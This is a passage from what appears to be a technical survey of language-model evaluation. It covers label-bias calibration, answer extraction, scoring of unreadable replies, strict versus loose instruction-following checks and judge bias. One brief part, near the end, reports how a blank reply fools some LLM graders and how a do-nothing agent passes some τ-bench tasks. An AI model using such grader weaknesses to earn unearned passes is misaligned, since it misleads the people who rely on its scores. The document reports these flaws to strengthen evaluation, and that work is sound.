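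The evaluator then divides each real review's probabilities by these figures and picks the label with the larger result. If a review gets 58% for "Positive", the results are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, the division moves the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs.

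The method corrects a model's preference for some labels over others. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this is not calibration in the usual sense, which means matching probabilities to observed frequencies. The method needs no labeled data beyond the examples in the prompt, and it raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But the evaluator has to repeat it for each prompt, because the preference depends on the wording, the examples and even their order. Reordering four examples could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%.

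Contextual calibration assumes that an empty question gives the model no reason to prefer any answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can fail when the task is to compare two texts. If both fields contain "N/A", the texts match, and the model may take the match as evidence that one follows from the other. On QNLI, a dataset that asks whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

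### PriDe: moving the options around

In multiple-choice tests, the preference is often for a particular letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved all the correct answers on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, to the same position in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A, and 41.2% with every correct answer at D.

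Such a model might favour the letter A or whatever option comes first. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the correct answer when it appeared under each letter. The standard deviation of these success rates was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that A no longer always came first, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters. The letters were therefore the main cause of this model's bias. In some other models, much of the bias remained without letters.

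Their correction, PriDe, handles both causes together. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of a prior for the letter and a belief about the option shown there:

P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × belief(option at i)

To separate the two factors, the evaluator asks the same question several times, rotating the options so that each option appears once at each letter. Averaging the logarithms of a letter's probabilities over the rotations gives the log of its prior plus a constant, which is the same for every letter because every letter has held every option once. Applying softmax to the averages then gives the prior.

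With two options, the evaluator can do this by averaging log-odds. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 77.8% when A labels the first option and 60.9% when it labels the second. The log-odds are 1.25 and 0.44. Their average, 0.85, corresponds to a prior of 70% for A, and half their difference, 0.41, corresponds to a belief of 60% in the first option.

Repeating every question would be expensive, so the evaluator does it for a small sample, perhaps 5% of the test, and averages the priors. For each remaining question, one run and a division are enough. Suppose the prior for A to D is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the model's probabilities for a new question are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1):

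| Option | Observed | Prior | Ratio | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 33% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 40% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 13% |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 13% |

The correction changes the model's choice from A to B. The model gave A a probability of 50% on this question, but it gives A 40% on an average question, so the content of this question raised A's probability only a little.

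PriDe uses no labels, but it assumes that a model's belief in an option does not depend on the order of the options, and that one prior fits all questions. Zheng and colleagues found some support for this in 20 models. PriDe mostly changed answers the model had been unsure of, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two. It changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

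The assumptions do not hold in other formats. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adapted PriDe to questions with several correct options, where it is unclear what the prior should be. Used alone, the adapted method lowered the share of fully correct answers in all seven models tested. Mistral 8B's share fell from 14.7% to 8.9%.

Ordered scales cause a different problem. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate film reviews from 1 to 5, then asked again with the meaning of the numbers reversed. Between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings changed, depending on the model, so the problem persists in models newer than those of 2023. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, neither PriDe nor contextual calibration reduced the number of changed ratings. One likely reason is that a model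 used to 5 meaning "very good" makes opposite mistakes on good and bad reviews, and dividing by a fixed prior cannot correct both.

### Batch calibration: using the average over the test

Batch calibration, the method of Zhou and colleagues, replaces the empty question with the average real one. The evaluator runs the model on a batch of M test questions, averages the log-probability of each label, and subtracts that average from the label's score on every question:

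scoreₖ(x) = log pₖ(x) − (1/M) Σᵢ log pₖ(xᵢ)

With two possible labels, the method sets the threshold at the batch's average log-odds. It needs no correct answers for the batch and no extra runs, and it works well with about ten questions. On 13 tasks with one example per label in the prompt, it raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered accuracy to 62.4%.

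An experiment from October 2026 shows what such a shift can and cannot fix. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) had five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters classify texts using 20 pairs of label words. When "rich" meant a positive film review and "poor" a negative one, Llama-3 answered "rich" 99% of the time and Qwen3.5 50% of the time. On a balanced test, a model that always gives the same label scores about 50%, as does one that guesses at random, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

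After eight examples, the models had collapsed onto one label in 45 of 86 combinations of model and word pair. Contextual calibration brought 16 of the 45 back to a roughly even split. Batch calibration did so for all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In those 36 cases, the model could tell the texts apart, but its threshold was badly placed. In the other nine, the log-odds carried no information about the text once the average was removed, so sensitivity was zero and the evenly split answers were no better than guessing.

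Guo and Yuan treat batch calibration as a way to locate the fault rather than a fix for a deployed system, because it needs a batch of test questions before it can correct any of them. Correcting a model's scores may also not fix the text it generates. Guo and Yuan built contextual calibration into the generation process of three diffusion models, which write by filling in masked words over several passes. It repaired only four of the 96 conditions they tried, though some of the 96 had not collapsed.

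### RBCorr: using a balanced sample

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) subtracts averages in the same way but takes them from a separate calibration set with equal numbers of questions for each correct answer. The evaluator needs labels only to choose these questions. A set of 100 questions was enough for stable results. The method assumes that, on a balanced set, a model without a preference would give every answer the same average log-probability.

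In February 2026, Bhatt and Ivanova tested RBCorr on 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, using yes/no questions, three-way questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and MMLU. The largest gain in their comparison of methods was on bAbI, a set of simple reading-comprehension questions, where Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 28.9 points.

| Model and dataset | Raw accuracy | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
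|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, bAbI | 59.0 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, bAbI | 86.6 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SNLI | 49.0 | 60.7 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU social sciences | 69.7 | 55.7 | 69.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU social sciences | 72.6 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 72.9 |

The raw bAbI answers already contained signs of the hidden ability. Llama-3.1-8B gave one of the two answers 91% of the time on a test where each was correct half the time. It scored 59.0%. The maximum score with that split is 59%, which a model can reach only by being right every time it gives the rarer answer.

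The correction also shrinks the measured benefit of instruction tuning, the training that turned Llama-3.1-8B into its Instruct version. The tuned model scores 27.6 points higher than the base model on reading comprehension before RBCorr, but only 0.8 points higher after it. Most of the raw gap therefore came from the base model's preference for one answer, which tuning largely removed.

On MMLU, RBCorr changed the accuracy of both models by less than a point in every subject area, because they had little letter preference to remove. Contextual calibration lowered the untuned model's accuracy there by between 9.5 and 14 points and made its answers far less even. The model's answers to an empty question were evidently a poor guide to its answers to real ones. But contextual calibration did best on SNLI, one of the sentence-comparison sets, so none of the three methods was best on every dataset.

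Bhatt and Ivanova also applied corrections fitted in one setting to another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain of a correction fitted in the new setting. 22% of transfers to another dataset succeeded, as did 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format. Zheng and colleagues had found that PriDe's priors carried over reasonably well, but mostly between subject areas of MMLU, where the format stays the same.

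Because the correction transfers poorly, a corrected score is limited evidence about a product. The 87.9% was measured on Llama-3.1-8B with one prompt format and one dataset, using a shift fitted to both. A developer could ship that shift in a tool that always asks the same kind of question. In a general chatbot, users write their own prompts, so a stored correction would usually not help.

### Length normalisation

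When the evaluator scores the text of each option instead of its letter, the total log-probability favours short options. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* divides this total by the token count. This length normalisation is meant to correct the preference for short options and uses no labels.

Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 10%, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 70%. The short option has the higher total probability, at 10% against 8.4%. After normalisation by length, the long option scores much higher, with an average log-probability per token of −0.83 against −2.30.

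This reversal may be an overcorrection. Dividing by length assumes that each token lowers the log-probability by about the same amount, but the later tokens of a familiar phrase are often nearly certain, as "States" is after "United". Averaging can therefore replace a preference for short options with one for long, predictable options. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, removing the letters and comparing length-normalised options usually reduced the bias but also usually lowered accuracy, and they advise against it as a remedy.

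Length normalisation also does not remove a model's preference for particular words. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 labelled texts "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a dataset with equal numbers of each. Guo and Yuan tried length normalisation on 15 collapsed cases, including pairs of words with different token counts, and it fixed none of them.

### When the correct answers are not balanced

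Batch calibration assumes that the correct answers are spread evenly over the labels. If they are not, it corrects for the test's real imbalance as if it were the model's preference. The model from the start of this section has evidence centred on +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. With a threshold of 0 and no preference, it is right 84% of the time, whatever the mix of true and false statements. If only 10% of the statements are true, the average evidence is −0.8. Batch calibration moves the threshold to that average, so the model answers "yes" to 42% of the false statements and its accuracy falls to 62%.

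Traces of this appear in the results of Zhou and colleagues, who tested a variant that uses labelled questions to choose how much of the average to subtract. On PaLM 2-S, the labels added only one point on average, but they added 8.9 on the CB dataset, 5.7 on MRPC and 2.0 on QQP. In all three datasets, some answers are correct more often than others. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC, for example, are paraphrases.

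RBCorr's balanced sample is meant to avoid the problem, and in the example it would leave the threshold at 0. Bhatt and Ivanova did not test this advantage, because all their datasets were balanced. That may be why batch calibration, which uses no labels, came within 2.4 points of RBCorr on bAbI. PriDe does not need balanced answers, because each option appears at every letter regardless of where the correct one started.

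An evaluator who knows the test's mix of correct answers could go further and make the model's answers match it. In the example, the evaluator would raise the threshold until the model says "yes" to exactly 10% of the statements. Accuracy would then rise from 84% to 92%, though the model would be no better at judging statements. The gain would come from the evaluator's knowledge of the test. A model that can't judge the statements at all would gain even more. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to 82% if it were made to say "yes" at random 10% of the time instead of half the time.

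On a balanced yes/no test, shifting the threshold cannot improve the accuracy of a model with zero sensitivity, which gets half the answers right wherever the threshold lies. The 87.9% on bAbI must therefore come mostly from information in the model's own log-odds, since the evaluator supplies only the threshold. But that threshold is set for a test with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and a content filter that receives mostly harmless posts would need a different one.

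Information about individual questions helps models much more than one number for the whole test. In a prompt experiment, Xu and colleagues told three models how many options were correct in each multiple-answer question. The average share of fully correct answers rose from 33.0% to 54.0%. Telling the models only the average number of correct options across the benchmark lowered it from 33.0% to 27.3%. The 21-point gain shows that the models often knew which options were best but not how many to select. Reporting the 54% as their ability to answer such questions would be wrong, because working out how many options are correct is part of the task.

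### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

These distinctions were central to a dispute about whether language models know English grammar. In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada gave models 80 sentences and asked of each, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They reported that the models were biased towards "yes" and failed to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In signal detection terms, the first finding concerns the threshold and the second concerns sensitivity, so showing the first does not establish the second.

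The question also tests more than grammar, since the model has to know what "grammatically correct" means and report its judgment in words. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared such questions with direct measurement, which computes the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and counts the model as correct if the first is higher. Direct measurement generally did as well as asking or better. Hu and Levy conclude that failing the question is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

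Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, applied the direct method to the disputed sentences. They turned each sentence into a minimal pair by writing a second one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except deeply nested clauses, where people were also below chance. The less probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people tended to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models they analysed.

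A paired comparison removes the threshold, because a tendency to say "yes" doesn't affect which of two sentences gets the higher probability. But it is an easier task. An observer with a d′ of 2 and a well-placed threshold judges 84% of single cases correctly, but picks the right member of a random pair 92% of the time. Minimal pairs are easier still, because the two sentences share nearly all their words. So answer preference doesn't account for the whole gap between paired and single-case scores.

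Leivada and colleagues replied in 2024 that people judge sentences one at a time. If models need a second sentence for comparison, they argued, that is already a difference from humans. They also argued that if probability reflects grammar, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue against expecting such a threshold. In their analysis, a sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is and on whether it is grammatical. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", since people seldom write about several moons. The two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same message, so the difference in their probabilities is mostly due to grammar. The analysis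 predicts that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences will overlap in probability when they are not compared in pairs, and they did in a study of 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

This justifies using minimal pairs to measure what a model's probabilities encode, but it does not show that the model can judge a sentence in isolation. A user who asks about one sentence needs the model to do that. The evaluator who writes a minimal pair supplies a matched alternative and guarantees that exactly one of the two sentences is correct, but the user has no such alternative or guarantee.

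In a second experiment that bears more directly on the objection, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave four models the same task as the human participants, one sentence at a time, with C for correct and N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but the oldest model, davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants by the original study's answer key, while davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance. Removing davinci3's preference therefore did not make its single-sentence judgments accurate, even though its probabilities ranked nearly all the minimal pairs correctly.

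The answer key is debatable. It marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that kind. Some of the "yes" answers counted as errors may reflect a real difference in what speakers accept, and shifting the threshold cannot settle which answer is right.

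## Extracting the final answer from free text

When a model answers in sentences, the evaluator has to find the answer in the text before marking it, such as the 30 in "So there are 30 eggs left." A benchmark run can produce tens of thousands of replies, so a program usually extracts the answers with a rule. Changing that rule moved one model's accuracy by 36 points on the same outputs.

### How extractors work and how they err

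Suppose a question asks how many eggs remain when a shop has three boxes of 12 and six eggs break. The correct answer is 30. The model writes, "3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 6 = 30, so the answer is 30. That fills two boxes, with 6 left over." A person can see that the reply is right.

A fixed-marker extractor takes whatever follows an agreed marker. In GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems that Verma used, the marker is four hash marks. The egg reply has none, so this extractor returns nothing. A last-number extractor returns 6. A flexible-pattern extractor searches for several common phrasings. It returns 30 if it tries "the answer is" first, but 36 if it takes the first number after an equals sign.

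Evaluators often chain such rules. The extractor in *SEPAL* (2026), a paper on combining language models, first removes the model's reasoning block, then looks for explicit final-answer markers near the end of the reply, then for weaker patterns. If nothing matches, it returns an invalid result. The last rule in a chain can be risky. *ABCD* (2026) describes the fallback in the code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The fallback takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. "I" is one of those letters, so a reply that says only "I am not sure" would count as choosing option I.

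A symbolic equivalence check recognizes that 1/2, 0.5 and 50% are the same number. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a tool called Math-Verify, which cleans up the extracted answer and converts it into an algebraic expression that software can compare with the key. The evaluator still needs a rule for finding the expression in the reply. In one of the paper's modes, the extractor accepts a match only if it is the only one, so it extracts nothing from a reply with two candidates.

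The remaining two kinds of extractor use a language model. In one, a second model reads the reply and returns the answer. In the other, the evaluator hands the reply back to a model and asks for the answer again. Both can cope with phrasings that no pattern anticipates. All six kinds can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one:

| Extractor | How it can fail a right answer | How it can pass a wrong one |
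|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker | The reply leaves out the marker | The reply puts 30 after the marker, then changes its answer to 28 |
| Last number | The reply adds a remark after the answer | A reply that concludes 28 ends with "and not 30" |
| Flexible pattern | A pattern matches an intermediate step | An intermediate step happens to equal the key |
| Symbolic equivalence check | The software cannot parse the answer | Asked to factorise x² − 1, the model just repeats x² − 1 |
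| Language model as reader | The reader misses a late correction | The reader works out the answer itself |
| Second call | The new answer replaces a right one | The new answer supplies what the first reply lacked |

### The same replies under three rules

Verma tested three extraction rules on one frozen set of Qwen3-8B's replies. Taking the last number gave 1,192 correct answers out of 1,319 (90.37%), taking the number after the hash marks gave 1,159 (87.87%), and using a flexible pattern gave 720 (54.59%).

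The flexible rule tried "answer is", "final answer" and a closing equals sign, and used the last number only if none of these matched. It could therefore differ from the last-number rule only where a pattern matched, so in at least 472 replies a pattern picked out a wrong number when the last number was right. Verma inspected the replies and found that the wrong numbers were intermediate arithmetic. The hash-mark rule lost its 33 answers because some replies continued after the marker or gave their final value later.

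The highest of the three scores isn't necessarily the most accurate. Verma did not label the replies by hand, so the 90.37% may include some false passes. The last-number rule did well because this model usually ended with its answer, but it would fail correct replies that mention another number afterwards. Verma recommends an equivalence check in principle, tested on a hand-labelled sample that includes units, intermediate numbers and malformed answers.

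Verma also advises using the same extractor for every model, but a shared rule can still suit some models better than others. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied several extractors to five open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. On GSM8K, R1-Llama-8B scored 69.2% and the much larger Qwen3-32B scored 33.3% with the flexible rule from a widely used evaluation toolkit. With a rule built around phrases such as "the correct answer is", R1-Llama-8B scored 63.1% and Qwen3-32B scored 89.6%.

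In one reply to an MMLU question, Qwen3-32B gave its final answer in mathematical typesetting and used the option's text instead of its letter. The strictest extraction rule found nothing, and another took a letter from the middle of the model's reasoning. A third, which takes the last single capital letter, returned the "C" from a unit of measurement.

### Asking for the answer again

Jo and colleagues propose a method called answer regeneration, which avoids most of these rules. The evaluator switches off reasoning and gives the model the original question, the model's whole first output and the word "Answer:". For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator then compares the probabilities of the option letters, as in option-probability scoring. For other questions, a simple rule can extract the answer from the short new text.

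On MMLU, regeneration beat the best rule for each model by 1.2 to 5.0 points. It also put the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which the best rules had not done. This ordering only shows that the result matches what people expect of larger models, though Jo and colleagues take it as a sign of accuracy. Their human check is better evidence. People read 300 replies on which the rule and the second call disagreed, and the second call matched their reading of the reply's answer far more often than the rule did. In a similar check on GSM8K, the second call was right in 16.3% of disagreements and the rule in 6.1%, so neither was right in most of them.

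A second call runs a model again, so it may return a different answer from the one in the first reply. Jo and colleagues tested this by using other models for the second call. When Gemma-3-1B, which has about a billion parameters, extracted the answers from Qwen3-32B's replies, the MMLU score was 86.9%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B extracted its own. A model that small could hardly score 86.9% by answering the questions itself, so nearly all of those answers must have been in the first replies.

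R1-Llama-8B's replies, by contrast, scored 64.8% under the best rule, 68.8% when R1-Llama-8B made the second call and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. The first replies were the same each time, so the last 3.7 points came from switching the model that made the second call. The experiment does not show whether Qwen3-8B was better at interpreting muddled replies or answered some questions itself, which it could have done, since it scored 72.2% on MMLU without any reasoning.

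The problem is clearest when the first reply stops before reaching an answer. Jo and colleagues limited replies to 4,096 tokens, and 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's replies and 6.7% of R1-Llama-8B's stopped mid-reasoning. If such a reply contains no answer, the second call has to produce one. For Qwen3-32B, the best rule already got 37.1% of the unfinished replies right, so they can account for at most 1.8 of the 5.0 points that regeneration gained. For R1-Llama-8B, the same calculation gives a maximum of 4.9 points, which could explain its entire gain of 4.0.

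Jo and colleagues acknowledge that an answer regenerated in a second call can contradict one stated explicitly in the first reply. They recommend using the same model for both calls, because choosing a final answer is part of what the evaluation should test. This keeps another model's knowledge out of the score. But the score then reflects both calls, so it applies to a product only if the product also makes the second call. A user who gets only the first reply may see reasoning that breaks off without an answer.

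### Language models as readers

Evaluators who use a language model to extract answers need to check its work. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) did so for *LogicSkills*, a formal logic benchmark in which GPT-4o cleans up each reply before software checks the logic. They sampled 100 replies and had GPT-4o judge whether each extracted answer was faithful to the original, and it flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case. In the clear error, the tested model had revised part of its answer midway and the extractor had kept the old version.

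Rabern and colleagues put the extraction accuracy at 98–99%, but their audit is too small to establish that. GPT-4o checked its own extractions. A human review of ten unflagged cases found no errors, but no person looked at the other 85. At 95% confidence, finding no errors in ten cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% among all unflagged cases.

*KCSAT-ML* (2026) reports a larger comparison for a benchmark of exam questions. Its judge, GPT-5, sees the correct answer and decides whether the reply matches it. For questions with whole-number answers, fixed rules could parse 74.1% of 95,072 replies, and the judge agreed with the rules on 99.31% of those. In 351 of the 483 disagreements, the judge passed a reply that the rules had failed, and in the other 132 it did the reverse. That split is more than two to one towards leniency, although the paper concludes that the judge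 has no systematic tendency either way. Some of the 351 may be the rules' mistakes. The comparison also leaves out the 26% of replies that the rules could not parse, where a judge is most needed.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used an automated judge, but human checks found that it gave too much credit on MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. The researchers then switched to extracting the option letter and comparing it with the key.

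A reader model that sees the question can solve it instead of just extracting the answer from the reply. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports that small models, when told to extract an answer, often worked out the correct one from their own knowledge. The researchers lacked the resources for a larger reader, so they used patterns instead. Many evaluators still show the reader the question. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) sends each question and reply to GPT-4o mini and gives its result priority over that of the patterns. *Promptception* (2025) has the reader infer the "most likely intended answer" when no pattern matches, which encourages it to guess.

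If 20 out of 100 replies contain no answer and the reader can solve 80% of the questions itself, it could add 16 points to the tested model's score. Withholding the question from the reader prevents most of this inflation. The reader may still need the list of options to turn "Jupiter" into C, but an evaluator can supply the options without the question.

Some graders pass replies that contain nothing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave graders a question, the correct answer and a reply consisting of a single blank space. GPT-4o passed the blank reply on 9.4% of the questions in one dataset and 25.5% in another, while OpenAI's o1 passed it on well under 1% in both. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically for grading, passed it on 66.8% of MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems. Hiding the question from the grader substantially reduced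 false passes on replies like this. One possible reason is that a grader given both the question and the correct answer compares that answer with its own solution and overlooks the reply.

A grader that uses no language model can make the same mistake. τ-bench tests customer-service agents and marks them mainly on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. On some tasks, the database should stay unchanged and the reply needs no particular wording. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Evaluators can easily find such faults by running empty replies through the whole marking process. If the empty replies score above zero, or above chance on a multiple-choice test, the excess comes from the marking.

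### When no answer can be read

Some replies defeat every extractor, and the evaluator then needs a rule for them. Suppose model X answers 100 four-option questions. The extractor can read 80 of its replies, and 60 of those are right. Model Y is tidier: 98 of its replies are readable and 66 are right. With N questions, u unreadable replies and c right answers, three common rules give:

| Rule for unreadable replies | Score | Model X | Model Y |
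|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | c / N | 60% | 66% |
| Guess at random among four options | (c + u/4) / N | 65% on average | 66.5% on average |
| Drop them from the denominator | c / (N − u) | 75% | 67.3% |

Model Y scores higher under the first two rules, and model X scores higher under the third. If the unreadable replies contain answers that a better extractor could find, X has between 60 and 80 right answers and Y has between 66 and 68, so the readable replies alone don't show which model did better.

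Counting unreadable replies as wrong gives the lowest of these scores and combines wrong answers with failures to present the answer as asked. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* uses this rule, but it hardly matters there because the extractor failed to find an option in only 1.5% of 345,600 replies, and in at most 4.2% of any one model's replies.

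*ABCD* replaces each unreadable reply with a random guess, so a model that never answers would average 25% on a four-option test. Guessing also adds noise, and model X's score would vary by about two points from one set of guesses to the next. An evaluator can remove this noise by awarding a quarter of a mark for each unreadable reply.

Dropping unreadable replies means assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is often too generous, because hard questions tend to produce long replies that run into the token limit. When few replies are readable, the result can be meaningless. Berriche and colleagues report a model with only two readable replies in 1,000, both correct, that scored 100.0% under this rule and 0.2% when the rest counted as wrong. *Promptception* drops GPT-4o's refusals on the grounds that they reflect content moderation rather than ability,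 but someone who asked the same question would still get no answer.

An experiment by Rabern and colleagues shows why it is useful to calculate accuracy both over all replies and over only those that choose an answer. They trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B to translate sentences into logical notation and to build counterexamples, then tested whether it had become better at judging which conclusions follow from an argument. Accuracy over all replies fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, but the share of replies that chose any of the listed conclusions also fell, from 97.3% to 61.0%. Among those replies, accuracy fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%. Most of the overall drop therefore came from the trained model failing to choose an answer in 39% of its replies, often because it carried over the format of its training exercises.

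### Strict and loose scoring

Some benchmarks test whether a model follows instructions about form, so omitting a required marker can itself be a failure. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words" or "use no commas". Strict accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model's unedited reply satisfies every instruction.

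Strict checking can fail a reply over a detail. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that produce the bold type break the match. The loose version therefore tries three edits:

- removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic type
- removing the first line, which might be "Sure, here it is:"
- removing the last line, which might be "Hope it helps."

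The three edits can be combined to give eight versions of the reply, including the original, and an instruction counts as followed if any version passes. GPT-4 scored 76.89% on the strict measure and 79.30% on the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.07% and 46.95%. UK Government BEIS's *IFEval*, an implementation of the benchmark for the Inspect software, uses the same edits.

Loose accuracy passes a reply if any edited version of it meets the instruction, which makes the test easier in ways unrelated to formatting. Suppose the limit is 100 words and the model writes 108, including a 12-word opening line. Removing that line leaves 96 words, so the reply passes, although the user received 108. Zhou and colleagues use a word-count instruction as their example of a false pass, and they present loose accuracy as a complement to the strict score.

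Prompts with several instructions allow another kind of false pass, because the program checks each instruction against the eight versions separately. If the same prompt also asks for a title and the reply puts it in the opening line, the original satisfies the title instruction and the shortened version satisfies the word limit, so the reply passes both even though no single version does.

Because the unedited reply is always among the eight versions, the loose score can never be lower than the strict one. For GPT-4, the gap is 2.4 points, so such false passes can have added no more than that. Someone would have to read the replies that changed from fail to pass to tell how much of the gap is fair correction and how much is error.

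Both measures remain in use. *CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction-following in Brazilian Portuguese, reports strict and loose scores because some models add headers or stray formatting to replies that otherwise comply. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports only strict accuracy in its main text. It illustrates the difference with a reply that opens with a polite sentence and then gives valid JSON, a data format that programs read. The loose check passes this reply, and a person would hardly notice the extra sentence, but a program that expects only JSON would fail to read it.

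### Whether following the format is part of the competence

The argument for counting format failures as wrong is that the prompt specified the format, and a growing share of model output goes to other software that needs the answer in the agreed place. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong for BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks. It asked models to box the final answer with a typesetting command and marked replies without an extractable answer as wrong, because such failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test.

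For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, extraction failed on 13.33% of English replies and 97.99% of Korean ones, so its Korean score could not have been higher than about 2%, however many of its answers were correct. The researchers argue that the gap must at least partly reflect the model's ability in Korean, because the instruction was the same in both languages. They then added patterns for Korean phrasings and marked all the Korean replies again. After this change, Gemma's failure rate is 1.14% in one of their tables, but another lists 43.4% of its replies as unreadable. On either figure, more than half of the replies contained an answer outside the box, so the raw score had mainly measured whether the model used the box.

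The researchers also read 160 of the replies from which the extractor still could not get an answer. Only two contained a valid answer, which supports counting such replies as wrong. The ranking of the 15 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new orders. However, such a correlation can stay close to 1 even when a single model's score changes enormously.

The opposing argument is that the format usually exists for the evaluator's convenience. Berriche and colleagues reviewed the eight benchmarks in their cybersecurity audit and found that none is intended to measure format compliance. People cite scores on medical or legal questions as evidence of knowledge, and a missing box is weak evidence that a model lacks it. Format failures also vary between models. In *ABCD*, the main extraction pattern worked on over 95% of replies from most models, but on only 70–80%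 of those from two DeepSeek models. Using that pattern alone would have marked up to 30% of these two models' replies wrong, whatever their answers.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) shows that extracting the final answer before scoring can shrink a measured gain. It tested methods that use one language model to improve another's prompt. One method raised Gemma 4's score from 67.7% to 73.8%, a gain of 6.1 points. The researchers then had another model, Qwen 3.8-27B, extract the final answer from the replies that had failed. Both scores rose above 90%, and the gain shrank to 1.5 points. They conclude that the improvement came mainly from better adherence to the format.

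The new prompt looks slightly better when each kind of error is compared with its earlier rate. If the second model's extractions were correct, format failures fell from 23.4% of replies to 18.8% and wrong answers fell from 8.9% to 7.4%, so each fell by between a sixth and a fifth. Most of the gain was in format because most of the errors were format failures.

For a developer whose software reads Gemma's output with a fixed pattern, the relevant gain is the full 6.1 points. It is 1.5 points for a developer whose software can find the answer anywhere in the reply, and for a researcher who wants to know whether the model has become better at solving problems. An evaluator can serve all of them by publishing both the share of right answers and the share of replies in the required format. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early-grade literacy, makes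 this possible by labeling each verdict with the method that produced it. Six patterns read the multiple-choice replies, and a language model handles only those that match none of them. Anyone with the records can therefore calculate the score with or without the answers that the language model found.

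## Correcting the bias of automated judges

When a task has no answer key, such as "write a polite complaint to my landlord", evaluators often use a judge, usually another language model, to grade the replies. The judge either marks each reply on its own, for example as harmful or harmless, or picks the better of two. Correcting the judge's verdicts doesn't change the tested system's replies, so if the evaluator restores marks that good replies wrongly lost, the system still gets credit only for what it wrote. This makes correcting the judge easier to defend than transforming the system's own output, as long as the corrected score is closer to what careful human graders would have given. Some popular corrections don't aim to match those graders.

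### Length-controlled win rates

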